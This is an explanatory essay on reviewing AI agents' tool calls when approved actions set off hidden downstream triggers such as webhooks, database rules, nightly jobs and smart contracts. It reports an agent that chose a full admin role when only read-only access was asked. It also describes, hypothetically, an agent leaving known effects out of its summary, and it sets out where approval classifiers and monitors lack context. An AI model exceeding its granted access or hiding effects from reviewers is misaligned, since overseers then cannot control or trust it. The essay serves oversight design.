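# Reviewing AI agent actions that set off other automatic systems

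## What happens between an approval and its consequences

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as editing files, sending emails, changing database records or moving money. An action is one call by the agent that changes the state of some system, so closing an account is an action but looking one up is not. Because models make mistakes, many companies have a reviewer approve or reject proposed actions before they run. The reviewer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

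Agents work on systems that are linked by standing rules, many of them older than the agent. Under these rules, a change in a company's database, for example, can cause a change in its ordering software or document store. An approved action can therefore set off further changes that nobody approves. The reviewer often cannot see the rules, so it is unclear how a review should take those later changes into account.

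### How an agent proposes an action and a reviewer decides

A model produces text, so to close an account it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that other software executes. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, defines the steps. A server, such as a program that provides access to a database, publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The client, the application running the model, passes this list to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call to the server, which executes it. The result then goes back to the model, which chooses its next step.

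A person can review a tool call after the model chooses it and before the client sends it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call and that the client show the user the inputs before sending it. The standard leaves the interface design to whoever builds the application.

The simplest way to review an action is to apply a fixed rule. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that allow a tool, block it or make the agent ask first. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that deny rules apply in every mode. These rules match the form of a tool call without accounting for its purpose.

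When an agent's action needs approval, a person sees a prompt. Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for running agents, lets developers either have the agent wait for an answer or store the request so that someone can approve it from a dashboard days later. According to Cloudflare's *Actions*, the prompt draws on a record that holds the action's name, a summary, the inputs, the permissions the call needs and a risk level. The developer writes the summary and sets the risk level when defining the tool, before the agent makes any call. If nobody answers, the request can go to someone more senior. The sample code for an expense claim in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* schedules a reminder after four hours and passes the claim to a manager after 24.

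The third kind of reviewer is a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this arrangement, which began to become the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

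OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option that applies only when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox, the set of files and network access the agent may use freely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewing agent that receives a compact transcript and the exact request, then returns a decision with its reasons. The reviewer can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does. According to OpenAI's account of the research, it judges each request by what the user wanted, where the action would run, what the security rules allow and how much harm could follow.

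The reviewer's view is the information the reviewer has when deciding. For all three kinds of reviewer, it is mainly the call itself, plus varying amounts of the conversation that led to it. Cloudflare's record has no field for what other systems will do once the call succeeds.

### The kinds of trigger

A trigger is a standing rule that makes a system act automatically when an event occurs or at a set time. A downstream effect is a change that another system makes because of the agent's action, through one or more triggers. Triggers differ in how fast they run and whose authority they run under.

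Database rules are the fastest. In PostgreSQL, a common open-source database, a trigger runs a function whenever someone inserts, updates or deletes data in a given table. A row-level trigger runs once for each changed row, so an update of 40 rows runs it 40 times. PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* explains that the function runs in the same transaction as the statement that fired it, so an error in either rolls back both. The function normally has the permissions of whoever made the change, but its author can mark it to run with those of its owner, who may have far wider rights. The function can also change data and so fire more triggers. A chain in which each automatic response sets off the next is called a cascade, and PostgreSQL sets no direct limit on how many levels deep one can go.

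A webhook is a message that one system sends to another automatically when an event occurs. Someone subscribes once, giving an address and the events of interest, and the messages then go out in near real time. The receiver determines what happens next. GitHub's *About webhooks* lists posting a notice to a chat channel and deploying code to a production server among the ordinary uses, and GitHub may send much the same message for either. GitHub's log contains the message and the receiving server's reply, which need not mention everything the server went on to do. The log goes back only three days, and only a repository's administrators can open the log for that repository, according to GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries*. Messages can also arrive late. For example, the payments company Stripe retries a failed delivery for up to three days, according to its *Set up a webhook endpoint with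 Workbench*.

A scheduled job is a program that runs at fixed times and acts on whatever state it finds. The agent changes a record, and hours later the job reads it, with no message linking the two events. Jobs don't always run on schedule. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, an operator can suspend a job, and unless the job has a starting deadline, the runs it missed start as soon as the operator lifts the suspension. Records of these runs are also limited. According to Google Cloud, Kubernetes by default keeps the logs of a job's last three successful runs and its latest failure, which for a nightly job covers about three nights.

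Build and deployment pipelines compile, test and release code. On GitHub, they can start when something happens in a repository, at a set time, or in response to an event elsewhere (*Events that trigger workflows*). Whether one pipeline sets off another can depend on which token it uses, a detail few reviewers would think to check. In an example from GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, a pipeline labels a new issue. The label can start other pipelines if the first one uses a token that the owner has stored, but not if it uses the token that GitHub issues for the run.

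A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets when its conditions are met. On Ethereum, the blockchain that *Introduction to smart contracts* covers, no user controls a contract after deployment. It runs as programmed, it can call other contracts, and nobody can reverse an interaction with it. It runs only when a transaction calls it, and it can't get information from outside the blockchain on its own. A separate tool called an oracle has to supply that information, such as whether an order has ended or a parcel has arrived.

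| Kind of trigger | Who executes it | After what delay | With whose permissions | Where it is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database rule | The database | None; same transaction | Whoever made the change, or the function's owner | No dedicated log unless someone sets one up |
| Webhook | The receiving server | Usually seconds; days if delivery fails at first | The receiving server's own | Sender's delivery log; receiver's log, if it keeps one |
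| Scheduled job | A scheduler | Until the next run | The job's own account | Scheduler's history, often only a few runs |
| Build or deployment pipeline | The pipeline service | Until the event or set time, plus the build | A token for the run, or a stored one | The service's run history |
| Smart contract | The blockchain network | None once a transaction calls it | The contract's own code and balance | The public blockchain |

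As the permissions column shows, only a database rule runs by default with the permissions of whoever made the change. The others run with their own, so an agent without permission to cancel an order can still trigger a cancellation. Narrowing the agent's permissions does not by itself prevent this.

### An example: 40 supplier accounts

In an invented case, a company's supplier database contains 40 duplicate accounts, and an employee asks an agent to clean them up. The agent proposes one action, setting the accounts' status to "closed". A human reviewer in the finance department reads "40 rows updated, can be set back" and approves. The agent makes the change and reports success.

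Three triggers then act on it:

1. Within seconds, a webhook tells the ordering system that the accounts have closed. Twelve of the 40 each hold a standing order, because at some point somebody attached the order to the duplicate instead of the original. The ordering system cancels all twelve.
2. An oracle reports each cancellation to a smart contract that holds the terms of the order. The contract charges the company a fee of 500 euros each time, 6,000 euros in all.
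3. At 02:00 a scheduled job deletes the documents of every closed account, all 40 of them.

When a supplier really does go out of business, it makes sense for the rules to stop orders to it, settle what the contract requires and clear out old papers. Whoever wrote the rules took "closed" to mean that the company had stopped dealing with the supplier, but the employee meant that the record was a spare copy. Neither the agent nor the reviewer can see the settings of the ordering system, the terms of the smart contract or the job's timetable.

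Real software has similar effects. In Stripe's system, deleting a customer also immediately cancels the customer's active subscriptions. The example reply in Stripe's *Delete a customer* gives the customer's identifier and confirms the deletion, but doesn't list the subscriptions. According to Stripe's *Cancel a subscription*, a cancelled subscription is largely unchangeable, and charges already pending still fall due unless someone deletes them by hand. This effect is easier for a reviewer to catch than the one in the invented case, because Stripe documents it on the same page as the call. The documentation for the call that closes a supplier account wouldn't mention standing orders, because that rule belongs to a different system with a different owner.

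### A correct description and an uninformed approval

The reviewer's screen correctly described the action as a reversible update to 40 rows. The approval was still uninformed, because it led to twelve cancellations, 6,000 euros in fees and the loss of 40 sets of documents, and the screen showed no sign of these effects. The question is how a review should treat an action's downstream effects when the action is described accurately but the reviewer cannot see the triggers that cause them.

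The wording "can be set back" seems inaccurate, since any reader would take it as a promise that nothing lasting would happen. But the reviewer would have learned no more about the standing orders from a stricter wording, such as "40 status fields updated, and the status field can be set back".

Other review failures can cause the same damage but need different remedies. In one, the agent does more than anyone asked. Anthropic reports an internal case in which Claude was told to provide read-only access to billing data but selected a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier stopped it by comparing the request with the proposed action. The same comparison would not reveal a problem with the supplier accounts, because the employee wanted those 40 accounts closed and the agent proposed to close exactly those.

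A reviewer can also misread what is on the screen, or not read it at all. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To test how much attention people pay when approving them, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them more careless than usual, but the gap between them and the classifier is wide.

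In every one of those trials, though, the danger was visible in the text of the command. The study measured whether a reviewer notices visible danger, so a high score is not evidence that the reviewer would catch a webhook that appears nowhere in the call. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may let a risky action through when it lacks context about the user's environment.

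Users of smart contracts face a related problem called "blind signing", which means approving a transaction without understanding what it will do. Ethereum's non-technical *Introduction to smart contracts* attributes this to raw transaction data that is very hard for people to read, and work is under way to translate that data into plain language. Translation helps when the facts are present but unreadable, so it would not have solved the finance reviewer's problem, because the sentence they had was already easy to read.

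The last of these failures is concealment. If the agent had found the webhook's settings during its work and left them out of its summary, the reviewer's view would be incomplete because of something the agent did, and the remedy would be to make agents more honest or to check their summaries against the evidence. In the example, the agent doesn't know about the webhook, so it has nothing to hide. Reviewers can find it hard to tell the two cases apart. The reviewing agent in OpenAI's Auto-review, for instance, sees the conversation and tool output but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. If an agent merely guessed in that reasoning that closing the accounts might cancel some orders, and didn't mention it, its request would look the same as one from an agent that had never considered the possibility.

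## Tracing which effects an action can set off

If the finance reviewer had a list of every trigger in the company, they could work out what closing the 40 accounts might set off before approving it. They would do this by searching a graph of rules, a method database researchers developed around 1990 for rules inside a single database. The researchers also proved what the method can and cannot guarantee.

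### From triggers to a graph

An event-condition-action rule describes a trigger by the event that starts it, the condition that must then hold, and the action that follows. The three triggers in the supplier example become five rules because the webhook and the oracle only pass on messages, so each needs a second rule to act on its messages. The sixth rule below is new and unrelated to closing accounts.

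| Rule | Event | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, webhook | An account's status changes to "closed" | None | Send a message to the ordering system |
| R2, ordering system | The message arrives | The account holds a standing order | Cancel the order |
| R3, oracle | An order's status changes to "cancelled" | None | Report the cancellation to the smart contract |
| R4, smart contract | The report arrives | The contract covers the order | Charge 500 euros |
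| R5, nightly job | The clock reaches 02:00 | An account's status is "closed" | Delete the account's documents |
| R6, new suppliers | A new account opens | None | Request a tax form |

Each rule is a node in the graph, and an edge runs from rule A to rule B when A's action can cause the event that triggers B. A reviewer can start from the agent's action and follow the edges to find the rules it could set off.

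This definition misses the nightly job, R5. Its event is the clock reaching 02:00, which no action causes, so no edge leads to R5 and the search would never find the loss of the documents. The agent's action affects R5 through R5's condition, by creating closed accounts for the job to find. The graph therefore also needs an edge from A to B when A's action can make B's condition true.

With that addition, reachable effects have an exact definition. Let R be the set of triggers in place and *a* the agent's action, and write x → r when x can cause r's event or make r's condition true. Then:

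- S₁ contains every rule r in R for which *a* → r.
- Sₖ₊₁ contains everything in Sₖ, plus every rule r in R for which s → r for some s in Sₖ.

Because R is finite, the sets stop growing after at most as many rounds as there are rules. The reachable effects of *a* are all the changes that the rules in the final set could make.

For the 40 accounts, the search runs as follows:

1. Closing the accounts causes R1's event and makes R5's condition true, so S₁ is {R1, R5}.
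2. R1's message is R2's event, which adds R2. R5 deletes documents, and no rule responds to that.
3. R2's cancellation is R3's event, which adds R3.
4. R3's report is R4's event, which adds R4.
5. No rule responds to R4's charge, so the search ends with R1 to R5. It never reaches R6.

This result would tell a reviewer that the action could cancel orders, incur fees and delete documents, but not how many orders or how much money, because the graph shows only which rules *can* fire. If no account holds more than one order, the fees could be anything from zero to 20,000 euros. The reviewer would have to check the ordering system's data to find the true figure of 6,000 euros.

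### What database research proved about rule sets

Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein (1992), in *Behavior Of Database Production Rules*, gave tests for three properties of a set of database rules. A set terminates if the rules always stop firing eventually. It is confluent if the database ends up in the same state whichever order the rules fire in. It is observably deterministic if the rules produce the same sequence of visible actions every time. When a test cannot guarantee a property, it identifies the rules responsible.

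The test for termination looks for cycles in the graph. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* explains that rules whose graph has no cycle are certain to stop, but that no procedure can decide for every set of rules whether it will stop. The supplier rules have no cycle, so they stop. *Decidability and Undecidability Results for the Termination Problem of Active Database Rules* (1998) looked for restricted rule languages in which a procedure can always decide termination.

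Rules that form a cycle may still stop. For example, a rule that splits any shipment over 20 kilograms into two equal halves can set itself off, so the graph contains a cycle, but the rule always stops once every box is light enough. Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that such cycles arise naturally, and that tests that look for an acyclic graph cannot show that these rules stop. Commercial databases of the period avoided the question by capping the number of recursive firings. According to *A dynamic approach to termination analysis for active database rules*, the cap guarantees a stop but can also halt a correct run partway. The paper proposes setting the limit from the rules' past behaviour instead.

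Tests also give too many warnings when they include edges for effects that can't happen. Baralis and Widom (1994), in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, give an example with two bank rules. The first sets the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance below 500 and a rate above 0%. The second raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and write the interest rate, so the 1992 test warns that they might set each other off forever. They can't, because the first rule sets the rate to 0%, which is outside the range that sets off the second. Baralis and Widom's method works out what one rule's action would do to the data that the other rule's condition selects, and drops the edge if the result is a contradiction. Here it leaves only the edge from the second rule to the first, so there is no cycle.

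The method provably finds every way in which an action could affect a condition, though it may also report some that never occur. Checking for contradictions is undecidable in general, so some false warnings are unavoidable. The proof assumes that the analyst has all the rules, written as database queries.

The over-warning is worse for confluence. Baralis and Widom's analysis guarantees confluence if every pair of rules commutes, meaning that running the two in either order gives the same result. Their test for commuting requires, among other things, that neither rule can activate the other, so any chain of rules fails it. In the supplier example, R1 activates R2, so the test gives no guarantee, even though R2 cannot run before R1 and the final state is the same every time.

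Sometimes the order does matter, so a reviewer cannot get a single correct list of effects. Suppose the ordering system looked up a notice period in the account's documents before cancelling an order. It would find the documents if the webhook arrived within seconds, but if the webhook arrived on a retry the next day, the nightly job would already have deleted them. *TAPInspector* (2021) raises the same concern about smart-home rules, which earlier checkers treated as running one at a time. By allowing for delays and rules running at the same time, it identified nine new types of harmful interaction.

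### The ramification problem

Logicians working on AI encountered the same difficulty earlier as the ramification problem, which is how to account for an action's indirect effects without listing them all in its description. The usual answer is to describe only the direct effects and derive the others from general knowledge about how things depend on each other. For example, the fact that closing an account cancels its orders would go in a separate rule, not in the description of "close account".

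The hard part is finding the right form for that general knowledge. In the late 1980s, Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith proposed writing it as constraints on which states are possible. After an action, one assumes the state that satisfies the constraints and differs least from the state before. For the suppliers, the constraint might be "no closed account holds a standing order". But if someone tries to close an account that has a standing order, the constraint doesn't determine whether the system should cancel the order or refuse to close the account.

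McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, argued for this reason that constraints are inadequate and that the background knowledge should consist of causal laws, which have a direction. The law "closing an account causes its orders to be cancelled" allows only one result. Database designers face the same choice. In PostgreSQL, a link between two tables can either block the deletion of a row that other rows depend on or delete the dependent rows too. A reviewer who knows only that the tables are linked can't tell which will happen.

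Logicians also had to decide where one action's effects end and the next step begins. In *The Ramification Problem* (2000), Thielscher suggests, as informal guidance, that a single step should cover everything that happens until some agent has a chance to intervene. This helps divide the supplier example into steps. The cancellations and fees follow within seconds, so they belong to the same step as the closure, and the reviewer has to consider them before approving it. The deletion at 02:00 is a later step if someone is watching before then and has the authority to suspend the job.

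### How often real rules form chains

The largest study of the question looked at IFTTT ("if this then that"), a service that links online accounts and household devices. Each rule, called a recipe, makes one event trigger one action, such as saving every email attachment to a cloud folder. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, analysed all 19,323 unique recipes that users had shared publicly by May 2016.

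The researchers labelled each event and action by who could observe it and who could cause it. A recipe counted as unsafe if it could pass private information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source control something more trusted. By this measure, 49.9% of the recipes were potentially unsafe, and 37.0% were unsafe whichever plausible labels applied. The researchers then examined 200 of the flagged recipes by hand and could not think of a realistic harm for just over a third of them.

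Those percentages are for single recipes. To count chains, the researchers looked for recipes whose action could start another recipe, either directly or through something physical such as heat or light. They had to rewrite some descriptions by hand, because the same event could appear as "turn switch on" in one recipe and "switch turned on" in another. They also didn't know which recipes any one person used, so they simulated users by drawing sets of recipes, 500 times for each method. Sets of 30 recipes, drawn in proportion to popularity, contained 1.2 chains on average. Sets of the 30 most popular recipes plus 10 random ones contained 2.0. The average chain was two recipes long, and more than half of the chains included a potentially unsafe recipe. In one such chain, anyone who could tag the user in a Facebook picture could add that picture to the user's phone album, and a second recipe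 then posted every new photo in the album publicly on Flickr.

The chain counts are probably too high for the recipes in each set, because many links depend on values the researchers couldn't see. For example, a recipe that sets a thermostat to 20 degrees will not start one that triggers at 25. A company's triggers may well chain more often than a random draw of household recipes, because staff write many of them to work together, but the study has no data on that.

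In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) revisited the question with 732 real rules from 28 users. A similar automatic analysis flagged about 57% of the rules. When the researchers read the rules in context, they judged that just over 3% of all rules could lead to harm through leaked information and that 8.6% posed serious risks of unwanted control. The sample was small and came from home-automation forums, and the study judged each rule separately. Still, if a reviewer received a warning for every flagged rule, most of the warnings would be false alarms.

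Newer work gives the graph to a language model. In *SHACR*, Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026) collected 203 smart-home rules from public sources and placed them in 70 simulated apartments. Of these rules, 88 took part in a conflict. In 38 cases the rules directly contradicted each other, such as by giving one air conditioner opposite commands. The other 50 conflicts arose through something the rules didn't mention. In one example, a robot vacuum cleans the hallway and sets off a motion sensor. A second rule treats the motion as a sign that somebody is home, and a third unlocks the front door.

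The researchers gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, either the text of the rules alone or a graph that also recorded physical effects, such as a running vacuum setting off motion sensors. The model found 48% of the conflicting rules with the text alone and 80% with the graph, while false alarms rose from 14 rules to 20. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised the share found to 90% and removed the false alarms, though the researchers expect worse results outside their test set. Without the examples, the model with the graph found only about half of the conflicts that ran through room conditions such as temperature.

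In the graph condition, though, someone had already recorded the missing links. The comparison is good evidence that a model reasons better about a chain when it has every link, but it doesn't help the finance reviewer, because nobody has put the ordering system's rules and the supplier database's rules in one graph. Like the hallway's motion sensor, a shared status field can link two systems whose rules don't mention each other.

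Cycles are also common in the automations that people now build around language models. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting applications by drawing a diagram of steps. Only 23% were a simple line of steps, and 19% contained a cycle. Many of those cycles may be harmless loops through a list, but a test that requires an acyclic graph would reject every workflow that has one. The templates show how people design workflows but not how the workflows behave when they run, and each diagram leaves out whatever happens beyond its own workflow.

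### Smart contracts as the favourable case

Tracing should work best on a public blockchain. On Ethereum, anyone can read a contract's compiled code and current data, and many developers also publish the source code. A transaction can pass through several contracts, but it either completes or fails as a whole. If any step fails and the calling contract doesn't handle the error, Ethereum undoes all the changes, though the sender still pays for the computation.

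These properties make simulation possible. A computer on the network runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the current state and reports which balances would change, without sending anything. This is called a dry run, and some wallets show users the result before they sign. Simulating the oracle's report of a cancelled order would show 500 euros leaving the company's balance. However, the finance reviewer approves a database update, and at that moment there is no oracle transaction to simulate. To construct one, the reviewer would already have to know about the chain of effects.

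Public code does not guarantee that anyone foresees what it can do. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and raised ether, the blockchain's currency, worth about 150 million dollars in the spring of 2016. In simplified form, its procedure for paying out an investor had three steps:

1. Check the investor's recorded balance.
2. Send that amount of ether.
3. Set the recorded balance to zero.

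On Ethereum, sending ether to a contract can also run that contract's code, and the sender's code waits until it finishes. In June 2016 an attacker used a contract that responded to each payment from The DAO by requesting another. The DAO sent ether before updating the recorded balance, so the repeated requests passed the balance check. With a balance of 10 ether, three nested requests would pay out 30. Programmers call the second request re-entrant because it enters the procedure before the first has left it. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth about 50 to 60 million dollars. Setting the balance to zero before sending the ether would have prevented this. The investors recovered their ether only because most of the network adopted a change to Ethereum itself that moved the funds.

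This is a cycle in the graph, because The DAO's payment starts the recipient's code, which starts another payment. The DAO's developers had written only half of the cycle, and the attacker supplied the other half later. Simulating the attacker's transaction would have shown the theft, but an ordinary investor's withdrawal would have looked normal. A simulation follows one path from one starting state, so it can miss effects that a graph search would include. The graph search covers every path, so it also reports many effects that never happen.

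Even a simulation of the right transaction can be out of date by the time the transaction runs. Other people's transactions may run first and change a price or a balance that the contract reads. An attacker who controls a contract can exploit this by leaving it in a harmless state while the victim's wallet runs the simulation, then changing it before the victim's transaction goes through. Traders guard against part of the problem by writing a limit into the transaction, such as a minimum amount to receive, so that it fails if conditions have changed too much.

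Simulation also stops at the end of the transaction. Programs that watch the blockchain can respond with further transactions, for example by selling a borrower's collateral after a large trade has pushed down its price. Those responses are effects of the trade, but they don't exist yet when the wallet runs its simulation.

### What defeats tracing

The search can only follow rules that the person running it can see, and most companies' triggers are less open than Ethereum's. When a webhook goes to another organisation, the trace ends. If the reviewer takes this to mean that there are no further effects, the search gives too few warnings, but if they assume that anything could follow, it warns about nearly every action. Documentation from the other organisation helps only if it is accurate. *In Specs we Trust?* (2025) tested this for Node-RED, another tool for building automations from ready-made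 parts, by comparing the inputs and outputs that each part declares with those that an analysis of its code detects. It treats any flow missing from the declaration as hidden.

Conditions that depend on data cause a different problem, because the data can change after the reviewer has looked at it. If a colleague attaches a thirteenth standing order to one of the duplicates after the approval but before the update, the ordering system will cancel that order too, and the company will owe 6,500 euros.

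Finally, people can add rules after the approval, which a trace made that day cannot include. A new webhook subscription normally applies only to later events, so one created next month will not respond to this month's closures. But the 40 accounts will still be marked "closed" next year, so a new scheduled job that processes closed accounts will act on them too.

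## What the reviewer can and cannot see

The finance reviewer has no graph of the company's rules but could learn some of the rules from experience. Suppose that a week earlier, at 15:00, the agent had closed one other duplicate account that also held a standing order. The same three triggers cancelled the order, charged a fee and, at 02:00, deleted the documents. A reviewer who had seen all of this would have known what closing 40 more accounts might do.

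A reviewer's view is limited by which systems' logs they read, whose activity they follow, how much detail the logs contain and how long they keep watching. They miss any effect of the agent's action that falls outside even one of these limits.

### Systems, identity and detail

The finance reviewer can read the supplier database's log, which shows one account changing from "active" to "closed". The cancellation is in the ordering system's log, the fee is on the blockchain and the deletion is in the document store's log. The blockchain is public, but the reviewer would need the contract's address to find the fee. If the company also shared the ordering system's log, the reviewer could find the cancellation but still not the deletion.

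Even with access to every log, a reviewer who searches by the agent's account will find only the status change, because the ordering system and the nightly job each used a separate account.

A shared identifier can link the records that different programs keep of the same chain of actions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents a convention for attaching trace identifiers to tool calls. The identifiers follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracking a request through several programs. Each program records the identifier and passes it on, so one search finds all their records, whichever accounts they ran under. For that search to find the cancelled order, the supplier database would have to copy the identifier into its webhook, and the ordering system would have to log it.

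Even then, the trail would not reach the nightly job, because no message links the job to the closure. Somebody would have to store the identifier next to the account's status and program the job to copy the identifier into its log.

Logs can also contain too little detail. The webhook's delivery log might show only that the ordering system received the message, and the job's log might read "1 account processed". The reviewer's own screen showed "40 rows updated", which doesn't distinguish the 12 accounts with standing orders from the other 28. But a log of every changed field in every system would hide one cancelled order among thousands of routine lines. The reviewer needs something in between, such as a line for each cancelled order giving its account and the reason it was cancelled.

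### How long a monitor has to watch

A monitor is a person or program that reads logs for a fixed time after an action. Suppose a job runs every T hours and the monitor watches for w hours after an action taken at a random time. The wait until the next run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T hours, and the monitor sees the run if the wait is no longer than w. The probability is therefore:

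P = min(1, w/T)

A six-hour watch has a 6/24, or 25%, chance of including a run of a nightly job. The chance is 3.6% for a weekly job and 0.8% for a job that runs every 30 days. Only a watch at least as long as the interval between runs is certain to include one.

People don't act at random times, though. The agent closed the earlier account at 15:00, eleven hours before the job, so a six-hour watch was certain to miss the deletion. It would also miss the deletion after any other closure between 09:00 and 17:00, because the wait is then 9 to 17 hours. To cover the whole working day, the monitor would have to watch for 17 hours.

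Repeating the watch helps only if the times vary. If n actions happen at independent random times, the chance that at least one watch includes a run is 1 − (1 − w/T)ⁿ, where w is the length of each watch and T is the time between runs. For five six-hour watches and a nightly job, that is 76%. If all five actions happened at 15:00, the chance would still be zero.

Seeing nothing happen in the hours after an action is also weak evidence that nothing will happen later. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a nightly job acts on closed accounts. If the agent closes an account at a random time and the reviewer watches for six hours, they will see nothing 75% of the time if the job exists, and every time if it doesn't. Seeing nothing therefore lowers the probability that the job exists from 50% to 0.375/0.875, or about 43%.

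The formula assumes that the job runs on schedule, so the monitor must watch for longer if the job is suspended or a webhook arrives on a retry two days later. The formula also gives only the chance that the job runs during the watch. To learn anything from the run, the monitor needs access to the right log and enough detail to connect the deletion with the closure.

### What deployed reviewers receive

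Current products send a human reviewer a description of the proposed tool call. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* covers applications that developers build on Claude's agent software. When Claude needs permission, the application receives the tool's name, its inputs and suggested rules for skipping the same question in future. For a shell command, the inputs can include a short description and a time limit as well as the command.

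OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists similar fields for Codex. A request can include the command, the folder it would run in and a reason, or the host and protocol when the agent requests network access. AWS's *FunctionInvocationInput* lists the fields that Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, sends to the application. They identify the function, its parameters, the group of actions the function belongs to and the agent requesting the call. None of the three products has a field for other automatic systems that the action might set off.

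A fixed rule can use information beyond its input. Claude Code users can have a script check each call before it runs, and Anthropic says the script receives information including the tool's name and inputs, the session, the working folder and the permission mode. Because the script is ordinary code, it could also query the ordering system and block the closure if the account has standing orders. By default, however, a script that times out doesn't block the call, so a slow reply from the ordering system would let the closure continue to the normal permission checks. A company that relied on this lookup would need to change that setting.

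When Claude Code itself sends requests to its auto mode classifier, they contain the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. According to Anthropic, they leave out the results of those calls. So even if the agent had opened the webhook's settings earlier in the session, the classifier wouldn't know what the webhook does. The reviewing agent in OpenAI's Codex sees tool output, so it might know, provided that the closure needed approval.

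Some of the classifier's default rules cover downstream effects. One blocks the agent from posting a comment that works as a command to a bot, such as one that starts a deployment. Another blocks the agent from committing a change that would make a build pipeline send secrets outside the repository, unless the user has approved what the pipeline will do and not just the commit. Anthropic can write these rules in advance because many software projects use the same kinds of automation, but it can't write one for a particular company's ordering system.

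The company could also give the classifier descriptions of its environment in ordinary language, with entries for things like deployment targets and key internal services. An administrator could add "closing a supplier account cancels its standing orders". Anthropic provides a command that drafts such descriptions from the project's files and from the hosts, storage locations and command names in recent sessions. Those sources are unlikely to mention a webhook in the supplier database, so somebody who already knew about it would probably have to write the entry.

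Claude Code also looks up one kind of fact for the classifier. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it checks whether any such work exists and passes on the answer. A similar check could count the standing orders on the 40 accounts, if a developer knew that the count mattered.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends showing human reviewers more than these products supply. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the relevant data sources and the potential consequences, and warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the action. Bedrock's built-in confirmation returns only the call, so the application's developer has to add the rest, but a developer who doesn't know about the webhook can't list cancelled orders among the consequences.

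The same gap affects how much scrutiny an action gets. As a baseline, AWS suggests one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and external communications. Closing duplicate accounts looks low-risk, but its downstream effects fall into the stricter categories, so classifying it by the call alone would be wrong.

### What tools declare about themselves

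A warning could also come from the tool. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

- Read-only: the tool doesn't change anything.
- Destructive: its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it.
- Idempotent: repeating a call with the same inputs is safe.
- Open-world: the tool deals with outside entities instead of a closed set of data.

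The hints are advisory. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), a client must not trust hints from a server it doesn't trust, and a missing hint defaults to the cautious answer. A tool without hints is therefore treated as one that may make destructive changes and have outside effects. As of March 2026, no client displayed the hints in its approval prompts, but they can still determine whether a prompt appears. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a destructive hint on a connected app's tool always triggers a prompt.

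Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the protocol's official registry on 27 July 2026 to find out how servers use the hints. They asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools, and 4,838 returned at least one, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools, so the census covers what servers declare and not how the tools behave. It also leaves out servers that run only on a user's own machine.

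One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one, which makes the hints look more widely used than they are:

| Share of tools with | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| An applicable "destructive" classification, yes or no | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A declaration that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

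The destructive hint is set on 65.8% of tools, but most of these are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. That leaves 12.9% of tools on which the hint distinguishes destructive changes from harmless ones. Many tools have no hint, and a client should assume those tools are destructive, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how many tools are destructive. The 12.9% and 3.1% figures barely depend on the largest publisher, unlike the figures for hints in general.

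Better coverage would not have helped the finance reviewer, because even if the tool for closing accounts had all four hints and each was correct, they would not have shown that the ordering system would cancel twelve orders. The hints would describe the tool as not read-only, not destructive (a user can set the status back), idempotent (closing an account twice has the same effect on the database as closing it once), and not open-world (it works on a single internal database).

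The tool's author can't fix this by choosing hints more carefully, because the hints are part of the tool's definition and the triggers depend on each company's installation. Two companies can use the same tool when only one has connected a webhook to its database. Even within one company, the hint is the same whether or not an account has a standing order. The author could mark the tool destructive to be safe, but the reviewer would then get a warning about every account closure and no indication of what to check.

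Model Context Protocol makes the related point that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. A group working on the hints is considering whether servers should calculate some of them when the tool is called. A server could then warn about the twelve accounts with standing orders, if it had access to the ordering system. The group is also considering hints on a tool's response, but those would arrive after the change.

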